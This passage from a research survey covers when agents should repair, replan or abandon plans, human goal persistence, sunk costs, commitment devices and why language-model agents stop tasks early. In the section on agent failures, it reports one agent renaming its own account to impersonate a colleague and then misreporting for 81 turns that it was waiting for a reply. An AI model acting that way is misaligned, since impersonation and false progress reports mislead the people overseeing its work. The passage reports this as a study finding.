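These results concern the worst case, and Nebel and Koehler accept that reuse often saves work in practice. Factories, for instance, write the production plan for a new part by editing the plan for a similar one, which works because similar designs need similar plans. Nebel and Koehler also concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if dropping a planned step has a disadvantage of its own.

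Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that repairing a broken plan is often better than replanning from scratch. Plan stability is how close a new plan is to the one it replaces, and it matters because observers and partners rely on what an agent has said it will do. Their repair method preserved more of the old plan than replanning did, and could also produce the new plan more efficiently. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, reports their figures for one set of test problems, in which repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. Across the problems in the 2006 study, the advantage of repair grew with the size of the task.

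Tewari, following Fox and colleagues, measures the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in one but not the other. Two plans with the same actions in a different order therefore have a distance of zero. Patrón and Birch propose a different measure of stability in *Plan proximity*.

### A threshold for repair

Tewari uses this idea to work out when an agent should repair a broken plan, replace it or give it up. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Tewari proved the results mathematically and checked them numerically on thousands of randomly drawn cases, which is good evidence that they follow from the assumptions. He did not test them on deployed agents.

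Let n be the number of steps left in the plan, and let the depth d be the share of those steps that the damage affects. V is the value of finishing by the best plan still available, and W is the value of giving up and doing something else, such as handing the task to a person. The three responses are worth:

Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·δ_R(d)·n
Replan: V − c_P − σ·δ_P·n
Abandon: W

Here c_R(d) and c_P measure the effort of working out the repair and the new plan. Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best one, and δ_R(d) and δ_P are the amounts of change per step. The stability price σ is the loss that each unit of change causes the people or systems that rely on the plan. Repair becomes less attractive as the damage gets deeper, while the value of replanning stays the same, so there is at most one depth at which the agent should switch from repair to replanning.

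Suppose a plan has ten steps left and V is 100. Replanning takes 20 off V and changes 0.7 per step. Repair at depth d takes 30d off V, makes the plan worse by another 20d and changes 0.5d per step. Repair is then worth 100 − 50d − 5σd, and replanning is worth 80 − 7σ.

| Depth of damage | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 2 | Replan, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 80 | 88 | 66 |
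| 0.4 | 80 | 80 | 76 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 80 | 70 | 66 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 80 | 64 | 66 |

With no penalty on change, the agent should repair the plan if the depth is below 0.40 and replan if it is above. With a penalty of 2, it should repair up to a depth of about 0.57. At a depth of 0.5, it should keep the repaired plan whenever the penalty is above about 1.11, even though a new plan would be better for the agent itself.

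Suppose that giving up is worth 70. With a penalty of 2 on change, replanning is worth only 66, so the agent should never replan. It should repair up to a depth of 0.50 and give up beyond that. Without the penalty, it would never give up, because replanning is worth 80 at any depth. Penalizing change therefore helps preserve the plan, but it can also make the agent abandon the goal sooner.

The form of the penalty also matters. If a supervisor has to approve every revision, and repair and replanning both lose 5 for this however small the change, the choice between them stays the same. But giving up needs no approval in the model, so at a penalty of 2 the agent would now give up beyond a depth of about 0.42.

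Measuring the depth of the damage also takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose σ is 0 and the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Without checking, the agent should replan, which yields 80. If it checks first, it can repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, which yields 85 on average, so checking is worth up to 5. If the damage is always deeper than 0.4, the agent should replan without checking.

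### How far damage spreads

A broken step can also affect the steps that depend on it. If all ten steps form a single chain, a failure in the first affects all ten, a failure in the second affects nine, and so on down to one. When each step is equally likely to fail, the average is 55/10 = 5.5. If the plan consists of five separate chains of two steps, a failure affects two steps half the time and one step the other half, for an average of 1.5. Tewari gives the general formula

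average number of steps affected = 1 + R/n

where R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The single chain has 45 such pairs and the five short chains have 5.

In the example with no penalty for changing the plan, an agent with the single chain should repair only if one of the last three steps fails. If the seventh fails, repair and replanning are equally good, and if an earlier one fails, the agent should replan. An agent with the five short chains should repair after any single failure, because the depth is never more than 0.2. A plan is therefore easier to keep when fewer of its steps depend on each other.

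These figures are upper limits on the damage. If the traveller finds another flight that arrives at the same time, the hotel booking and everything after it can stay the same, even though they depended on the cancelled flight.

### Living with a worn plan

A damaged plan may still work, only less well. Suppose two periods remain, revising the plan costs 6, and the damage costs 2 per period. The agent should leave the plan alone, because living with the damage costs only 4. In a simple version of his model, Tewari shows that the agent should tolerate damage costing up to

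κ / (2 − p)

per period, where κ is the cost of a revision and p is the chance that a new disruption will damage the plan again in the second period, whether or not the agent has revised it. With κ = 6, the limit is 3 if no disruption is expected and 4 if the chance is one half. Frequent disruptions make the agent more tolerant because any repair may soon be wasted.

An agent may be right to continue with a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh, because changing plans would take time and effort. Even a time-slice theorist, who thinks that what is rational for an agent now depends only on its present mental states, can accept this, since that time and effort are still in the future.

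Repairs can also make a plan harder to work with. Tewari calls this patch debt, by analogy with software that has had too many quick fixes. Suppose a disruption breaks the plan in every period, a repair takes 2 units of effort, a new plan takes 10, and each repair since the last new plan adds 1 unit per period. Replanning every time takes 10 units per period. Repairing three times and then replanning takes 6 + 10 units for the revisions and 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 for the debt. That is 22 units over four periods, or 5.5 per period, the lowest average of any regular cycle. The assumption that every repair adds debt may be wrong, because some repairs also tidy up the plan.

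### A test on travel plans

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared three ways of revising a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable:

- In full replanning, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a solver builds a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one.
- In hierarchical repair, a program without a language model finds the failed step and replaces the part of the plan that contains it, widening the repair if that does not work.
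- In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the existing itinerary.

They used 500 cases with one disruption, 125 of them unsolvable, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once. This table gives results for the most successful version of each method. The edits and the share kept are averages over successful repairs.

| Method | One disruption: success | Edits | Kept | Several disruptions: success | Edits | Kept |
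|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | 88.6% | 1.0 | 92% | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |

No method was best on every measure. With one disruption, replanning and hierarchical repair differed by only one success in 500 cases, but replanning changed the plan more than six times as much. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded more often than repair when it used the strongest of the three language models, but less often with either of the other two, at about 85% of cases.

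The choice between replanning and hierarchical repair depends on how much each edit matters to the traveller. Suppose a valid itinerary is worth 100 points minus σ for each edit, and a failure is worth nothing. With several disruptions, replanning averages 0.93 × (100 − 9.07σ) points and hierarchical repair 0.89 × (100 − 2.23σ). Replanning is better only if σ is less than about 0.6. A traveller who has arranged to meet friends along the way would probably set σ higher, but the benchmark does not measure how much travellers mind changes.

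Small repairs did not always require less computation than replanning. With one disruption, local editing used roughly twenty times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) as replanning did. Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but with several disruptions it reached its five-minute limit in 12 cases out of 200. Yuan and colleagues warn that the methods also differed in their search limits and feedback, so the results do not isolate the effect of repairing rather than replanning. Tewari finds the pattern consistent with his model, but he placed the results on his diagram by judgment, without fitting any numbers to them.

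The 125 cases without a solution tested whether the methods could detect that the traveller's requirements were impossible to meet. Hierarchical repair detected all of them, while replanning with one of the weaker language models detected only 85. Yuan and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if no valid itinerary exists, because failing to find a repair does not prove that none exists. Cohen and Levesque's release condition similarly requires a belief that the goal is impossible, which a failed search may not justify.

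### When the user changes the request

A plan can also break because the person who set the task changes their mind. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, studies which results an agent can keep in that case. Suppose it has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, all three results are still valid. If the user no longer cares about luxury, the agent can drop the rating filter and continue from the list filtered by location. If the user would rather stay near the airport, the location results are out of date, and so are the rating results based on them.

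An agent that judges each step separately may get the last case wrong, because the user has said nothing about ratings and the rating filter still looks valid. Chowdhury proves that if a fixed rule considers only whether a step's own requirement has changed, it can't always avoid out-of-date results while keeping repeated work to a minimum. The step can look the same whether or not the results it used are still good.

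He instead proposes asking a language model once what kind of change the user has made, and letting an ordinary program work out which steps depend on it. On a travel benchmark with 1,080 cases, a program given the correct kind of change always reached a correct answer and cost 43% less than restarting. Keeping every old result gave a correct answer in only 67% of cases. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged each step separately and 90% when it classified the change once, even though the requests in the classification test were paraphrased to make them harder.

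Chowdhury tested three language models, all now old, on artificial tasks. Judging step by step, the models achieved between 0 and 28% of the possible savings, and two of them sometimes reused outdated results. All three achieved the full savings with a single classification and reused no outdated results.

An agent can keep useful results without keeping the whole record of how it obtained them. In a test with real tool calls, agents that kept their results and their full message history passed 11% of tasks, the same as agents that restarted. Agents that kept their results but replaced the history with a summary of completed and remaining work passed 52%.

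The method works only if the agent has recorded what each step depends on. It cannot undo actions such as sending an email or paying a deposit. Chowdhury wrote the changed requests from templates or had them paraphrased, so real users' requests may be harder to understand.

### If replanning cost nothing

Language models are making it easier to produce a new plan. In the ten-step example, if replanning takes no effort and σ is 0, a new plan is worth 100 and a repaired one is worth 100 − 50d, so the agent should replan after every disturbance. If σ is 2, a new plan is worth 86, and the agent should still repair damage up to a depth of about 0.23. Tewari concludes that an agent that can replan without effort should keep its plan only for the sake of those who rely on it. He recommends that designers penalize agents for changing their plans.

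He qualifies this for small damage. If a repair also takes no effort and leaves the plan as good as a new one, the agent has no reason to replan. The agent's own later plans may also depend on the present one. If Ana has arranged the rest of her Monday around her visit to the housing office, moving the visit would disrupt those plans even if it affected nobody else.

A more serious limitation is that Tewari's replanning always finds the best plan available. A real agent has to estimate how good each plan is, and the plan that looks best is often one it has overrated. Suppose an agent has carried out half of a plan and knows from experience that the rest, once repaired, is worth 90. It produces ten new plans without using any time or resources. Each is worth 85, but the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. There is about an 82% chance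 that at least one new plan looks better than the old one, and the agent loses 5 whenever it switches. If it does this after every disturbance, the losses add up, just as mistaken decisions to quit do when a plan is reviewed repeatedly.

Noisy evaluation therefore gives an agent a reason to favour its existing plan, even when replanning takes no effort and nobody relies on the plan. This reason applies only if the agent knows more about the old plan than about the new ones. If the agent hasn't started the old plan, it probably chose that plan because it looked best among several, and may have overrated it as much as it now overrates the best-looking new one.

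An agent that knew how large its errors were could correct for them by lowering its estimates of the new plans. It would then see that the old plan was better, without needing a special rule. A bounded agent might instead switch only if a new plan looks better by a set margin. With a margin of 10, the chance of a mistaken switch in the example falls to about 1%. But if one of the new plans were really worth 98, it would clear the margin only about a third of the time.

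The model leaves out present bias, which is another reason to keep to a plan. For the agent partway through the two-step task, free replanning would only add another chance to quit, so the agent would gain from keeping to its plan even if nobody else knew about it.

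## What keeps people to their intentions?

People often hold on to a goal for longer than an ideal agent would, but they also often fail to do what they intend. The same person may refuse for years to give up the goal of getting fit and still seldom go to the gym. Psychologists have studied why people are reluctant to drop their goals, and both psychologists and economists have tested ways of getting people to act on them.

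### Keeping a goal before working on it

*Because I want to* (Chu and Schulz, 2022) tested whether merely choosing a goal makes people keep it. In the study, 56 adults read four stories about animals in trouble and chose which animals to help, such as hungry kittens or lost ones. Each choice came with a small online task, and one task was always longer, such as 20 clicks instead of 5. Adults who saw the tasks before choosing took the longer one in an average of 1.14 of the four stories. Other adults chose first, then learned that their choice required the longer task and that they could switch. They kept their original choice in an average of 2.89 stories, although they had not done any work toward it.

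Children aged four to six, who had to copy drawings instead of clicking, behaved much like the adults. Both groups were more willing to switch if someone else had already helped the animals they had chosen.

Ordinary preferences could explain part of the difference. The longer task always came with people's favourite animals when they chose before seeing the tasks, but only about half the time when they saw the tasks first. People who liked one set of animals enough to make 15 extra clicks would take the longer task up to twice as often when they chose first, or in up to 2.28 stories. The observed 2.89 is higher, but with fewer than 30 adults in each group, chance could account for the rest. Chu and Schulz call their study preliminary and add that people may have felt a duty to the animals they had chosen.

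Navigation games test this differently, because the situation can change after someone has set out. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, found that people choosing between two equally good destinations commit to one and stick with it after setbacks, even when the other has become easier to reach. This is what one would expect if people form intentions in Bratman's sense. Such commitment may take some years to develop. In *The development of commitment*, a study of 50 children aged five and six, only the six-year-olds committed to partial plans.

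### Losing sight of the alternatives

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Eleanor Holton, Grohn and colleagues studied how commitment grows as people approach a goal. (Eleanor Holton is a psychologist, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) Thirty people played a game in which they filled nets with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant emptying it, and only a full net earned a reward. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped.

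Suppose a net can hold 100 units and already contains 60 units of crab. If crab now comes in at 5 units a turn and fish at 25, filling the net takes eight more turns with crab but only four if the player starts again with fish. The player should empty the net and switch to fish, because the 60 units already in it do not shorten the remaining work enough.

The researchers compared the players with a program that simulated future offers and picked whatever would fill the net soonest on average. Players held on to their catch longer than the program would have, and the difference grew as the net filled.

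In a second session, symbols for the three kinds of seafood flashed on the screen before each turn, and players had to say where each had appeared. They located the symbol for their current goal faster and more accurately than the others, and their accuracy for that symbol improved the longer they pursued the goal. Players with a larger advantage for that symbol also tended to be more stubborn in the game (a correlation of 0.50).

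Players might want to switch because another kind had become plentiful, which the researchers call temptation, or because their current kind had become scarce, which they call frustration. Both influenced choices less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation fell further. Players close to finishing were therefore more likely to overlook a better alternative than to overlook a shortage of the kind they were already collecting.

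The same team tested 23 patients with brain damage, including five with damage in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low at the front of the brain. These five were less stubborn than the other patients and filled their nets faster. The estimate is rough because the group was so small, but brain scans of the healthy players pointed to the same area. The five patients' advantage may not extend beyond the game. Eleanor Holton told Science News, in *This new year, maybe resolve to quit*, that people with this kind of damage can struggle to hold down a job because they "cannot structure the future".

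### What stubborn goals are good for

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that sticking with a goal may be useful in ordinary life even if it loses points in a game. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner saves mental effort in the shop, because they can look only for the ingredients of that dish. Changing to a curry would mean recalling a different set of steps, and Molinaro (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias*, reports preliminary evidence that this effort contributes to persistence. If a housemate has already gone to fetch the pasta, changing the dish would also waste their time.

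The effort of switching cannot fully explain why people keep to their intentions, because they readily change their means while keeping the goal. A cook who finds no pasta in one shop may drive to another rather than consider a different recipe. An agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means would do the opposite.

The goal may also protect the cook from temptation. As models of present bias predict, a takeaway that didn't appeal in the morning can tempt a hungry person walking past it, but someone intent on making lasagne may not notice it. In one experiment that Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite, reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a relevant temptation, such as "basketball". If goals work this way, they help people follow Richard Holton's advice not to reconsider what they have decided.

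A goal can also supply motivation when its benefits are distant or hard to measure. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people take up a sport for one reason and play it for another. They may join a football game for exercise or company, but once it starts they want to win, which guides their next move in a way that wanting to be healthy does not. The desire to reach a goal can keep people going even after their original reason has gone, as when a runner finishes a race on an injured leg.

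Someone who ignored every alternative would still need a way to decide when to give up. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people compare their progress with a stored standard, such as the rate they had expected. Animals seem to do something similar when they leave a patch of food that yields less than the average for their surroundings. Ana would ask whether her claim was going as expected, not whether a walk would be more pleasant. This check would not have led her to reconsider her plan on Sunday, because nothing about the claim had changed. But like the robot Milou, she would not notice a better opportunity if one came up.

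These explanations imply that people should be more stubborn when temptation is likely or comparing options takes a lot of effort. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave open whether people adjust in this way. There is some evidence that they can. In a card game described in Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?*, players changed their behavior when told the odds of one suit dominating a round.

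### Is it only the sunk-cost effect?

The sunk-cost effect is people's greater tendency to continue with something because they have already put money, effort or time into it. People can commit to a goal before they have put anything into it, so sunk costs cannot fully explain goal commitment, though they might strengthen it later.

The best-known experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips fell on the same weekend, and it was too late to sell either ticket. Thirty-three chose Michigan. In another scenario, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million of a $10 million budget to finish an aircraft that a competitor had already surpassed. Only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on such an aircraft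 if the company had not yet started it.

Arkes and Blumer ran a field experiment at a university theatre, where season-ticket buyers were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

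Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 results and found an average sunk-cost effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The effect faded with time when people were deciding whether to use something they had paid for, but it was stronger after a long delay when they were deciding whether to put more money into a project. Knowing economics did not significantly reduce it. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, however, and people may act differently when they bear the consequences.

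Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios, but in an experiment with real incentives, people were less likely to continue the more they had already invested. In *Evaluating the sunk cost effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for one that was plainly better, but 23% kept the ticket they had earned. About a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

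Another weakness of the theatre experiment is that a higher price may have led people to expect better plays. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) avoided this by telling 1,806 people in advance that the price of entry to a paid counting task would be set randomly at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Paying $2 more led people to spend about 1.1 minutes longer on the task, which lasted 14 minutes on average. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance.

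They also varied how long people had to watch an advertisement before a YouTube video. A longer wait did not increase viewing overall, partly because more people left before the video began. Earlier field trials with water purifiers and mosquito nets also found no sunk-cost effect. Past spending probably does affect some decisions, but its influence on what people actually do seems much smaller than the scenarios suggest.

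### From intending to acting

A person can keep a goal and still do nothing about it. Many studies ask people what they intend to do and later check what they did. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so differences in intention account for 28% of the differences in behaviour. Other reviews cited in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* put the share at 18 to 23%. For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies, which puts the share at about 17%.

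These percentages do not show how many people follow through. If everyone in a group intended to exercise and half of them did, intention would account for none of the difference between those who exercised and those who didn't. Orbell and Sheeran instead sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted, a method Prestwich (2015) describes. In a review of such studies, Sheeran found that about half of those who intended to act did not.

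People who intend to exercise may differ from others in many ways, so correlations cannot show how changing someone's intention would affect their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviews 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen people. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

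If the scores follow bell curves, a person who received the treatment would have about a 68% chance of having a stronger intention than a person who did not, but only a 60% chance of doing more. These figures may still overstate the influence of intentions, since some treatments could have changed behaviour in other ways. For exercise, a later review by Rhodes and Dickau found a weaker link, with a rise of 0.45 in intentions and only 0.15 in behaviour.

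### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people should decide in advance when and where they will act. Such a plan, called an if-then plan or implementation intention, has the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y". Ana could have planned, "If I have finished lunch on Sunday, then I will sit down with the form." This would have linked the task to something she would notice anyway, so it could have helped even if she had left the folder on a shelf and forgotten it. She also would not have had to make a new decision when the moment came.

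Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that implementation intentions improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had a true if-then form, when people were strongly motivated and when they had rehearsed the plan.

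Publication bias may have inflated these figures, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and researchers run many trials with 50 people in each group. If only the trials that found a statistically significant benefit were published, their average effect would be about 0.5. Adding more trials published in this way would not correct the error.

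Large trials that report their results whatever they find are therefore especially useful. In *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked some of 877 gym members to choose the days and times they would attend over the next two weeks, and the others to record their past visits. Planning did not increase attendance. A defender of if-then plans can reply that choosing times in a calendar is not a full if-then plan, and that going to the gym repeatedly is harder than doing something once. Even so, the trial suggests that people should not expect an effect of 0.65 from a brief planning exercise.

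### Contracts with oneself

Unlike an if-then plan, a commitment device restricts people's choices or penalises them for changing course. In the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date they had chosen or until they had saved an amount they had chosen. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers there an account whose balance would go to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine after six months. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered a savings plan with regular instalments and a default penalty that clients set themselves.

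| Contract | Share who accepted | Effect of making the offer | Share of signers who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | After a year, balances had grown 81 percentage points more than in the control group | No penalty for failing |
| Deposit against smoking | 11% | 3 percentage points more passed the test | About two thirds |
| Savings instalments with a penalty | 27% | Average bank savings rose | 55% |

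Offering a contract can have a small overall effect even if the contract helps those who sign it, because few people may sign. Only 11% accepted the smoking offer, and the overall gain was 3 percentage points. If the offer affected only those who accepted, the contract made the difference for about 27% of them. The gain was still there in surprise tests after a year. But most signers lost their deposits, which left them financially worse off than if they hadn't signed.

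John's best explanation for the defaults is that clients set their penalties too low. This can also happen in the two-step task, where a fine of 0.5 is enough to prevent quitting. If the agent underestimates its bias and agrees to a fine of only 0.2, it starts, quits anyway and ends with a loss of 1.2. If no contract had been available, it might have foreseen that it would quit and not started.

Some people also sign commitment contracts by mistake. Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many chose a contract that penalised them for going too seldom, and attendance rose. But about half of these people also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often. One person is unlikely to need both, so many of the choices probably reflected confusion or a wish to please. Telling people that they tend to overestimate their future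 attendance made them less interested in the contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, and that paying them for each visit would have been a better way to achieve the same increase in attendance.

### Giving up what one cannot reach

A device that prevents quitting does harm when the goal is out of reach. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, Wrosch and colleagues (2003) asked people, including students and the parents of children with cancer, how easily they let go of goals they could no longer achieve and how readily they found new ones. Those who found it easier to do both generally reported greater wellbeing. *Quitting Impossible Goals May Actually Boost Wellbeing*, from Neuroscience News, describes a review of 235 studies that reached a similar conclusion. Letting go was associated with less stress, anxiety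 and depression, and taking up new goals with a greater sense of purpose.

Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already feel well may find it easier to move on. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly also cite an exception, a meta-analysis in which people at risk of depression had more symptoms if they let go of goals easily. Depression may itself lead people to give up too much. However, *A Thought of Ice and Fire*, a review of goals and low mood, suggests that low mood can be a useful signal when someone is deciding whether a goal is still worth pursuing.

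People also don't divide neatly into quitters and persisters. In another experiment that Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe, people who scored high on apathy tended to continue a sequence of actions for too long. They seemed to have trouble changing what they were doing, so someone who looks lazy before a task may look stubborn once it is under way.

The research on letting go mostly concerns goals that people already regard as unattainable. Ana did not regard her deposit as unattainable, and on Sunday a general readiness to let go would only have made it easier for her to quit.

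## Do agents built on language models finish their tasks, and what does persistence cost?

Agents built on language models now take on tasks of hundreds of steps, and they too sometimes stop before finishing. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model joined to a harness, the program around it. The harness shows the model the task and what has happened so far, carries out the action the model proposes, and adds the result to what the model sees next. This repeats until the model ends the task or the agent reaches a step limit.

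### Why such an agent stops early

Suppose someone asks an agent to find 100 faulty records and it stops after 60. There are at least four possible reasons:

- It cannot do the next step, for instance because it cannot open the remaining files.
- It has lost track of the task, and no longer takes account of the number it was asked for.
- It wrongly believes it has finished, perhaps because it counted some records twice.
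- It chooses to stop, knowing that 40 records remain.

Only the last resembles what Ana did on Sunday. Losing track is more like leaving the folder on a shelf, because the intention lapses without a decision to drop it. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has miscounted, but it has not broken its commitment, since Cohen and Levesque's release conditions let an agent drop a goal it believes it has reached. An agent that cannot do the next step has failed, and it may be right to stop. These comparisons concern only the agent's behavior and leave open whether a language model has intentions in Bratman's sense.

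A transcript of the run may not show which reason applies. "I have collected the records" could be the last message of an agent that miscounted, forgot the number or was not going to do any more. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that in 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent directing the others. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

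They also describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated company, where to find some files. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It never gave up, but it had stopped making progress long before the run ended.

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because a language model classified the runs, reading each one once. But they suggest that the last few messages are a poor guide to why an agent stopped. An experimenter can test for the cause by changing one thing, such as keeping count for the agent or not letting it stop, and seeing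 whether it then finishes.

### Reaching a count

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, made both changes in a set of test tasks called PushBench. The agent has to find N items of some kind, and a separate program, the verifier, checks each item it submits. If D is the set of distinct items submitted, and V(x) is 1 when the verifier accepts item x and 0 otherwise, the task is complete only when

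|{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N

In the main tasks, the agent searches the files of three software projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that fit a description, with nine tasks at each count. Submitting an item twice adds nothing. Each item is fairly easy, so a failure is less likely to mean that the agent lacked the skill.

Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no help. In the second, a gate kept it from ending the task or asking the user for help until the verifier had accepted enough items. In the third, the harness also recorded which items the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen, removed repeats, and moved on to the next unseen page. Here are the results for three OpenAI models in one of the harnesses, out of 36 tasks.

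| Model | Finished without help | Stopped early without help | Ran out of steps without help | Finished with the gate | Finished with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 0 | 33 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 3 | 22 | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 28 |

GPT-4.1 mini never stopped early. It used up its steps, and about nine in ten of its submissions were repeats. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 21 tasks, but the gate helped it finish only two more. When it could not stop, it mostly submitted the same items again, so stopping early was not the main obstacle in this harness. The gate helped the same model more in another harness, raising its successes from 11 to 17.

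Tracking had a much larger effect. Cai and colleagues tested its parts separately with GPT-4.1. Removing repeats did not improve on the gate, and remembering the search pages raised success to 44%. The further rise to 72% depended on a component that saved items the agent had already come across and submitted them, so some of the improvement came from software doing part of the agent's work. With a general-purpose memory of its earlier actions and observations, GPT-5.4 also reached 72%, but GPT-4.1 mini reached no more than 6%.

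In other PushBench tasks, the agent had to complete a number of small data jobs, checking and submitting each one. Without help or with only the gate, none of the three models finished any tasks. With tracking, they finished between 25% and 50%. But GPT-5.4 without tracking did not get a single job accepted, even when it needed only three, so it probably had trouble working in that harness at all. This makes the results weaker evidence about persistence.

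Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4. Both finished 7 of 9 tasks that asked for 50 items and 3 of 9 that asked for 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt, with instructions to track accepted items and the number remaining, did not change these totals.

This fall is partly to be expected because the task is longer. If an agent has a 7 in 9 chance of getting through 50 items, its chance of doing so twice in a row is about 60%, which would mean five or six successes in nine tasks. The actual result, three, is lower, but with only nine tasks the difference could be chance. Many failures were also partial successes, since the average number of valid items remained high. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better at 100 items.

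### Where longer tasks break

Collecting items means repeating much the same step, but in most long tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called HORIZON to measure what happens as such tasks get longer. They define a task's length as the fewest useful actions that would complete it, so an eight-step purchase is still a short task even if an agent takes 50 actions to make it. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks, and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

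As tasks grew, agents' success rates held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating system and database tasks, while even small additions made the robot tasks much harder. If the risk of error in each part were constant, success would decline more smoothly, like the decline caused by repeated reviews of a plan. The sudden drop suggests that errors in each part become more likely as the task grows, perhaps because the agent has more to remember and more of its own mistakes to work around.

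A language model sorted the failures into seven kinds. Nearly three quarters came from how the agent carried out the task, for instance misreading instructions, planning the next stage poorly or building on an earlier mistake. The rest came from false assumptions and two kinds of memory failure: information dropped out of the text that the harness gives the model, or the model failed to use information that was still there. One shopping agent filtered the products to show only new ones, then much later put a refurbished one in the basket. A written record can restore information that has dropped out, but it is less clear that it helps when the model fails to use information it already has.

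HORIZON has no category for giving up, so it cannot show how often an agent chose to stop. The categories also leave room for judgment. When two human experts labelled the same 40 runs, their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Following up over sixty days

An assistant that looks after someone's affairs has to keep tasks open while it waits for replies. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in eight worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems, such as an insurer demanding a premium that the bank shows as paid. The agent has to notice each problem in its daily messages and records, get any permission it needs and resolve the problem before a deadline. It starts a new conversation each day, carrying over its saved notes. This table gives each model's average over three runs.

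| Model | Recognised the problem in time | Took a suitable action | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 69% | 62% |
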